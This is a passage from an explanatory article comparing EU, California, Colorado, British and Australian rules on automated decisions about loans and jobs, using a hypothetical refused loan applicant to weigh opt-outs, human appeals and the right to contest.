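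A reviewer could still confirm every suspension without reading the file, so national authorities will have to check how reviews work in practice. The rule could also slow urgent suspensions. If a passenger reports an assault, the platform needs someone on duty who can block the driver within minutes. Large platforms can afford that, but it may be a burden for small ones.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets further requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that companies use to evaluate workers or end their contracts. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A reviewer must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, but warning people about it doesn't necessarily prevent it. Green would want evidence that reviewers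 can oversee the system effectively.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the new law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. A simple rule that suspends everyone with a rating below 4.5 may not count as AI under the Act, but it is covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to any automated processing of personal data.

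Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a company uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects them. The company must explain the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Because this right depends on the system being high-risk, it will probably have little effect on workers until December 2027. It would then help Karim even if an employee had made the final decision based on the software's recommendation, a case that Article 22 doesn't cover. However, it wouldn't entitle him to have the decision changed.

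## California's choice between opting out and appealing

European law mostly forbids companies from leaving important decisions about people to software alone. California permits this, but from 1 January 2027 a company that does it will usually have to let people either opt out beforehand or appeal to a person afterwards. The company chooses which to offer.

### Which decisions the rules cover

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) apply to a "significant decision", meaning one that gives or denies someone financial services, housing, education, work or health care. Work includes hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. Advertising doesn't count. The rules bind for-profit businesses, mostly larger ones, so they don't cover bail courts or child-protection agencies.

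California's new rules cover lending, but most ordinary borrowers won't benefit. The state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. Lending decisions based on that information aren't subject to the new rules, according to Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-Making Technology Regulations*. That would include most applications for a mortgage or car loan. But the exemption applies to the data, not the lender, according to the National Law Review. The federal act covers people who borrow for personal, family or household purposes, so a self-employed person who borrows for her business probably keeps the state's protection.

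The regulations apply only when a company uses software "to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A system falls outside them if, for each decision, a human reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has "the authority to make or change the decision". A lender whose staff do this for every application does not have to give applicants notice, an opt-out or an appeal under these rules.

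The definition sets no minimum time for a review, but Mondaq warns that a reviewer who always follows the software's recommendation may appear to be approving it without real scrutiny.

The California Privacy Protection Agency originally wanted a broader rule. Its November 2024 draft, *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered software that substantially helps a person decide. Companies complained that this could cover spreadsheets and calculators, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. Under the final wording, the rules don't cover a risk-scoring system if a loan officer also studies the rest of the file, even if she gives the score the most weight. In Europe, the score itself might count as the decision under the SCHUFA ruling.

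A covered company must notify people before it uses the software on their information. The notice must explain in plain language what the company will decide, which kinds of information affect the output, and how to opt out or appeal. It may leave out trade secrets and details that would help people commit fraud. After a decision, people can ask how the software processed their information and what output it gave.

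### One refused loan, two routes

Nadia, a hypothetical florist in Fresno, applies online for a $15,000 loan to buy a refrigerated van. The lender's software uses her bank statements to estimate her chance of default and rejects anyone above 10%. Her income stopped for three months while she recovered from an operation. The software treats the gap as a sign of a failing business, estimates her risk at 14% and rejects her.

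Suppose first that this lender offers an opt-out. The notice would have contained a link with a title such as "Opt-out of Automated Decisionmaking Technology". If Nadia had used it before applying, the lender couldn't have run the software on her statements and would have had to follow the alternative process described in the notice. It couldn't have required her to open an account to opt out, or punished her for opting out.

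The section on opting out sets no deadline or standard for the human decision she would get instead. A loan officer who asked about the gap would learn about the operation, but one who distrusts irregular incomes might refuse her as the software did.

Many people won't think of opting out until the software has turned them down. Nadia could still opt out then, and the lender would have to stop using the software on her information within 15 business days. But that section doesn't require the lender to reconsider the refusal. She would have to apply again and hope for a better result from a person.

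The lender could instead offer appeals. A business "is not required to provide consumers with the ability to opt-out" if they can appeal to "a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision". Nadia would then have to let the software assess her first. If she were refused, she could send in a letter from the hospital and her accounts from earlier years, which the reviewer would have to consider.

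If she appealed on 1 March 2027, the lender would have to acknowledge the appeal by 15 March and answer it by 15 April. The lender could take until 30 May if it told her why it needed longer, and by then somebody else may have bought the van.

A company need not offer an opt-out or an appeal when it uses software to assess whether applicants can do a job, or to assign work and pay. This exemption applies only if the software is used solely for that purpose, works for it, and does not unlawfully discriminate. Mondaq describes the exemption as a practical concession, since employers and gig platforms may make thousands of such decisions a day. The company must still give notice and explain the decision on request. But a rejected applicant sees only her own result, so she would struggle to show that the software doesn't work.

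### What each right costs, and who pays

The appeal is probably better for Nadia, because she was refused over one missing fact that she can supply. Someone who objects to being judged by a machine at all needs the opt-out, because an appeal comes after the machine has judged them, and the reviewer has to look at its output.

That respect may lead to worse decisions. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm, and loan officers who rarely decide cases themselves may be out of practice. An applicant with an ordinary record could easily do worse with a person, and she has little way of knowing in advance whether the software would treat her record as ordinary.

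Opting out can affect people who don't opt out. Suppose 1,000 applicants have a three-month gap in their income. Of these, 800 have failing businesses, and 30% of them would default. The other 200 were ill or caring for a baby, and 5% of them would default. Software that can't tell the groups apart estimates everyone's risk at 25%. If 150 of the 200 opt out, and the software learns only from those who remain, its estimate rises to about 28.5%. The 50 who stayed, perhaps because they never read the notice, look riskier because the other 150 opted out.

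Opting out could also help improve the software. Lenders never find out whether the people their software refused would have repaid. If loan officers approve some of the people who opted out, the lender could learn from those applicants' repayments where the software is too strict. But the lender would have to retrain its model on those records, and people who opted out might object to that too.

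An appeal helps only the people who file one. In 2024, patients and doctors appealed about one in nine Medicare Advantage refusals. If the lender refused all 200 applicants who had been ill or caring for a baby, and they appealed at the same rate, about 23 would appeal and 177 would not.

Appeals are attractive to companies because few people use them. If a lender refuses 3,000 of 10,000 applicants and 11.5% of the 3,000 appeal, its staff review 345 files. An opt-out would leave staff with more files to decide by hand if more than about 3.5% of all applicants used it. A lender that wants to save on staff will tend to offer appeals, unless it expects very few applicants to opt out. The rules allow a company to offer both.

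### Whether people have a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against a general right to have a person decide. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which is mainly about governments, he rejects four possible justifications for one: accuracy, the chance to take part and hear reasons, individual treatment, and harm to third parties. Machines are often more accurate than people, and human officials may also ignore what people tell them or judge them by their type.

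Huq would usually prefer a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce. A risk score is calibrated if, among 100 people who each get a score of 14%, about 14 default.

But software could be perfectly calibrated and still reject Nadia. If 14% of applicants with similar records default, the score is right for the group, even though a lender who knew about her operation might put her risk at 4%. Huq could reply that the lender should add a question about illness to its form. That would help Nadia, but the next applicant may have a gap for some other reason that isn't on the form.

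In *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2023), the computer scientists Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan argue that a rule's overall accuracy is not enough reason to presume it suits a particular person. Before applying the rule, a decision-maker should take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and should take more care when a mistake would do more harm. Cen and Raghavan ask how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain its prediction is, and how serious the harm could be.

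In practice, the lender might set aside any application with an unexplained gap and ask about it before refusing. Nadia wouldn't need to know about opt-outs or appeals. One could decide when to do this with a simple test. If *q* is the chance that a refusal is mistaken, *H* the harm a mistaken refusal does and *c* the cost of a check, a check is worthwhile when

*q* × *H* > *c*

A 5% chance of a mistake that does $3,000 of harm is an expected harm of $150. Checking the decision would cost $60, so someone should check it. But the lender would pay the $60, while Nadia would bear most of the harm, so the lender has little reason to check unless the law requires it.

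This right is hard to apply because everyone is exceptional in some respect. Meehl warned that people see far too many cases as exceptions, and a lender that investigated every oddity could make slower and less accurate decisions. Software cannot reliably pick out the cases that need checking either. It may detect that few earlier applicants had a record like Nadia's, but it cannot detect a hospital stay that nobody recorded.

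In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people should be able to speak for themselves when AI is used to make decisions about them. Urban chaired the California agency when it adopted its regulations. Their paper draws on the American tradition of due process, which gives people notice of a decision against them and a chance to be heard. They consider audits and design rules useful, but not a substitute for an individual's right to dispute a result.

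They also want lawmakers to specify how a challenge works instead of leaving it to companies. One of their models is the federal law on credit-card billing errors, which sets deadlines for both the customer and the card company. California's appeal has deadlines too, and the reviewer must consider the customer's evidence. But the reviewer can be one of the lender's employees, and the rules provide no further appeal outside the company. A Medicare Advantage patient, by contrast, can reach an independent reviewer. Nadia could complain to the agency that the lender had broken the rules, but the agency doesn't decide who gets a loan.

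Critics of individual challenges can point out that people with time, confidence and good paperwork will use them most. A lender could also reverse its refusal for everyone who complains about a medical gap without changing its software. Kaminski and Urban can answer that they want the right to contest in addition to regulation of whole systems. A duty to review similar refusals whenever several appeals succeed for the same reason would usefully link the two, but California's section on appeals doesn't include one.

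### Colorado, Britain, Australia and California's law on dismissals

Other governments have recently made different choices:

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| California's privacy regulations | Significant decisions without human involvement | Notice, an explanation on request, and usually an opt-out or a human appeal |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Important decisions that software materially influences | An explanation if the result is bad, correction of wrong data, and human review where "commercially reasonable" |
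| Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a right to contest the result |
| Australia's amended Privacy Act | Significant decisions that software makes or contributes to substantially | A general description in the organisation's privacy policy |

Colorado's law covers more decisions than California's, and even genuine human review doesn't necessarily exempt a system from it, according to Mondaq. The written standard for a review is also demanding. The reviewer must have training, consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output (Holland & Knight, 2026).

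The weakness is the phrase "commercially reasonable". A lender might argue that a $60 review is unreasonable for a $300 loan. That could be fair, but the same argument would deny reviews to people for whom $300 matters a great deal. The refused applicant can't sue over it either, because only the state attorney general can enforce the law, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

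Colorado does more than California for borrowers whose records contain mistakes. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) reports that the new right to correct data covers Gramm-Leach-Bliley data, even though the state's privacy law otherwise exempts it. If a lender denied someone a car loan because it had her income wrong, she could have the income figure corrected but not the resulting score, because the right doesn't cover predictions or opinions.

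The start date of Colorado's new law is less certain than that of California's. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement of an earlier Colorado act, SB 205, on 27 April 2026. Less than three weeks later, the governor signed SB 26-189 to replace it. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says the new law should take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it.

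The attorney general published draft rules in August 2026. AFSA (2026), a trade body for lenders, complained that companies might have two months or less between the final rules and the deadline. It said companies would need to find and train reviewers, give them access to the evidence and keep records of their work. AFSA has an interest in delay, but a lender that rushed these preparations might well end up with reviewers who only confirm the software's output.

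Britain's act keeps a general ban on solely automated decisions only where they use sensitive information, such as health records. A company can let software alone make other significant decisions if it provides the safeguards in the table. In Britain, Nadia would therefore have something like California's appeal, but she couldn't opt out.

*Human review*, the audit guidance from Britain's data regulator, the ICO, still refers to the older Article 22, but its advice also suits the new law. It tells organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. A lender with such a log would soon notice if medical gaps kept causing mistaken refusals.

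Australia requires much less. From 10 December 2026, organisations must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions their software makes or substantially contributes to, and the kinds of personal information it uses. This could help journalists and regulators find systems worth investigating. Nadia could learn from such a policy that software had probably assessed her application, but she wouldn't get an explanation of her own result or a person to reconsider it.

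California also has a 2026 law aimed at dismissals that AI alone decides. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill on workplace software the year before. The privacy regulations already treat a dismissal as a significant decision, and the exceptions for hiring and assigning work don't cover it. But an employer could comply with the regulations by offering an appeal, and a worker might then wait up to 90 days without pay for an answer. Involving a person before the dismissal also protects workers who would never appeal, provided that person does more than sign off on the AI's decision.

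### How often people use these rights

In California, companies that handle the personal information of at least ten million consumers a year must disclose how many requests to opt out of automated decisions they received, granted and refused. The figures for 2027 are due by 1 July 2028.

The required figures don't include appeals, so a large lender that offers only appeals may have no opt-outs to report and no duty to publish how many people appealed or won. Colorado requires companies to keep records for at least three years, according to Holland & Knight, but that requirement doesn't make the records public. The British override logs are also internal.

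There appear to be no public counts of how often people in Europe or Britain ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision. The health insurance figures are the nearest substitute, but a patient about to lose nursing care has more at stake than most loan applicants and often has a doctor to help her.

Publishing the number of appeals and reversals would be an easy improvement, but like the insurers' figures, those numbers wouldn't show how many unchallenged refusals were wrong.
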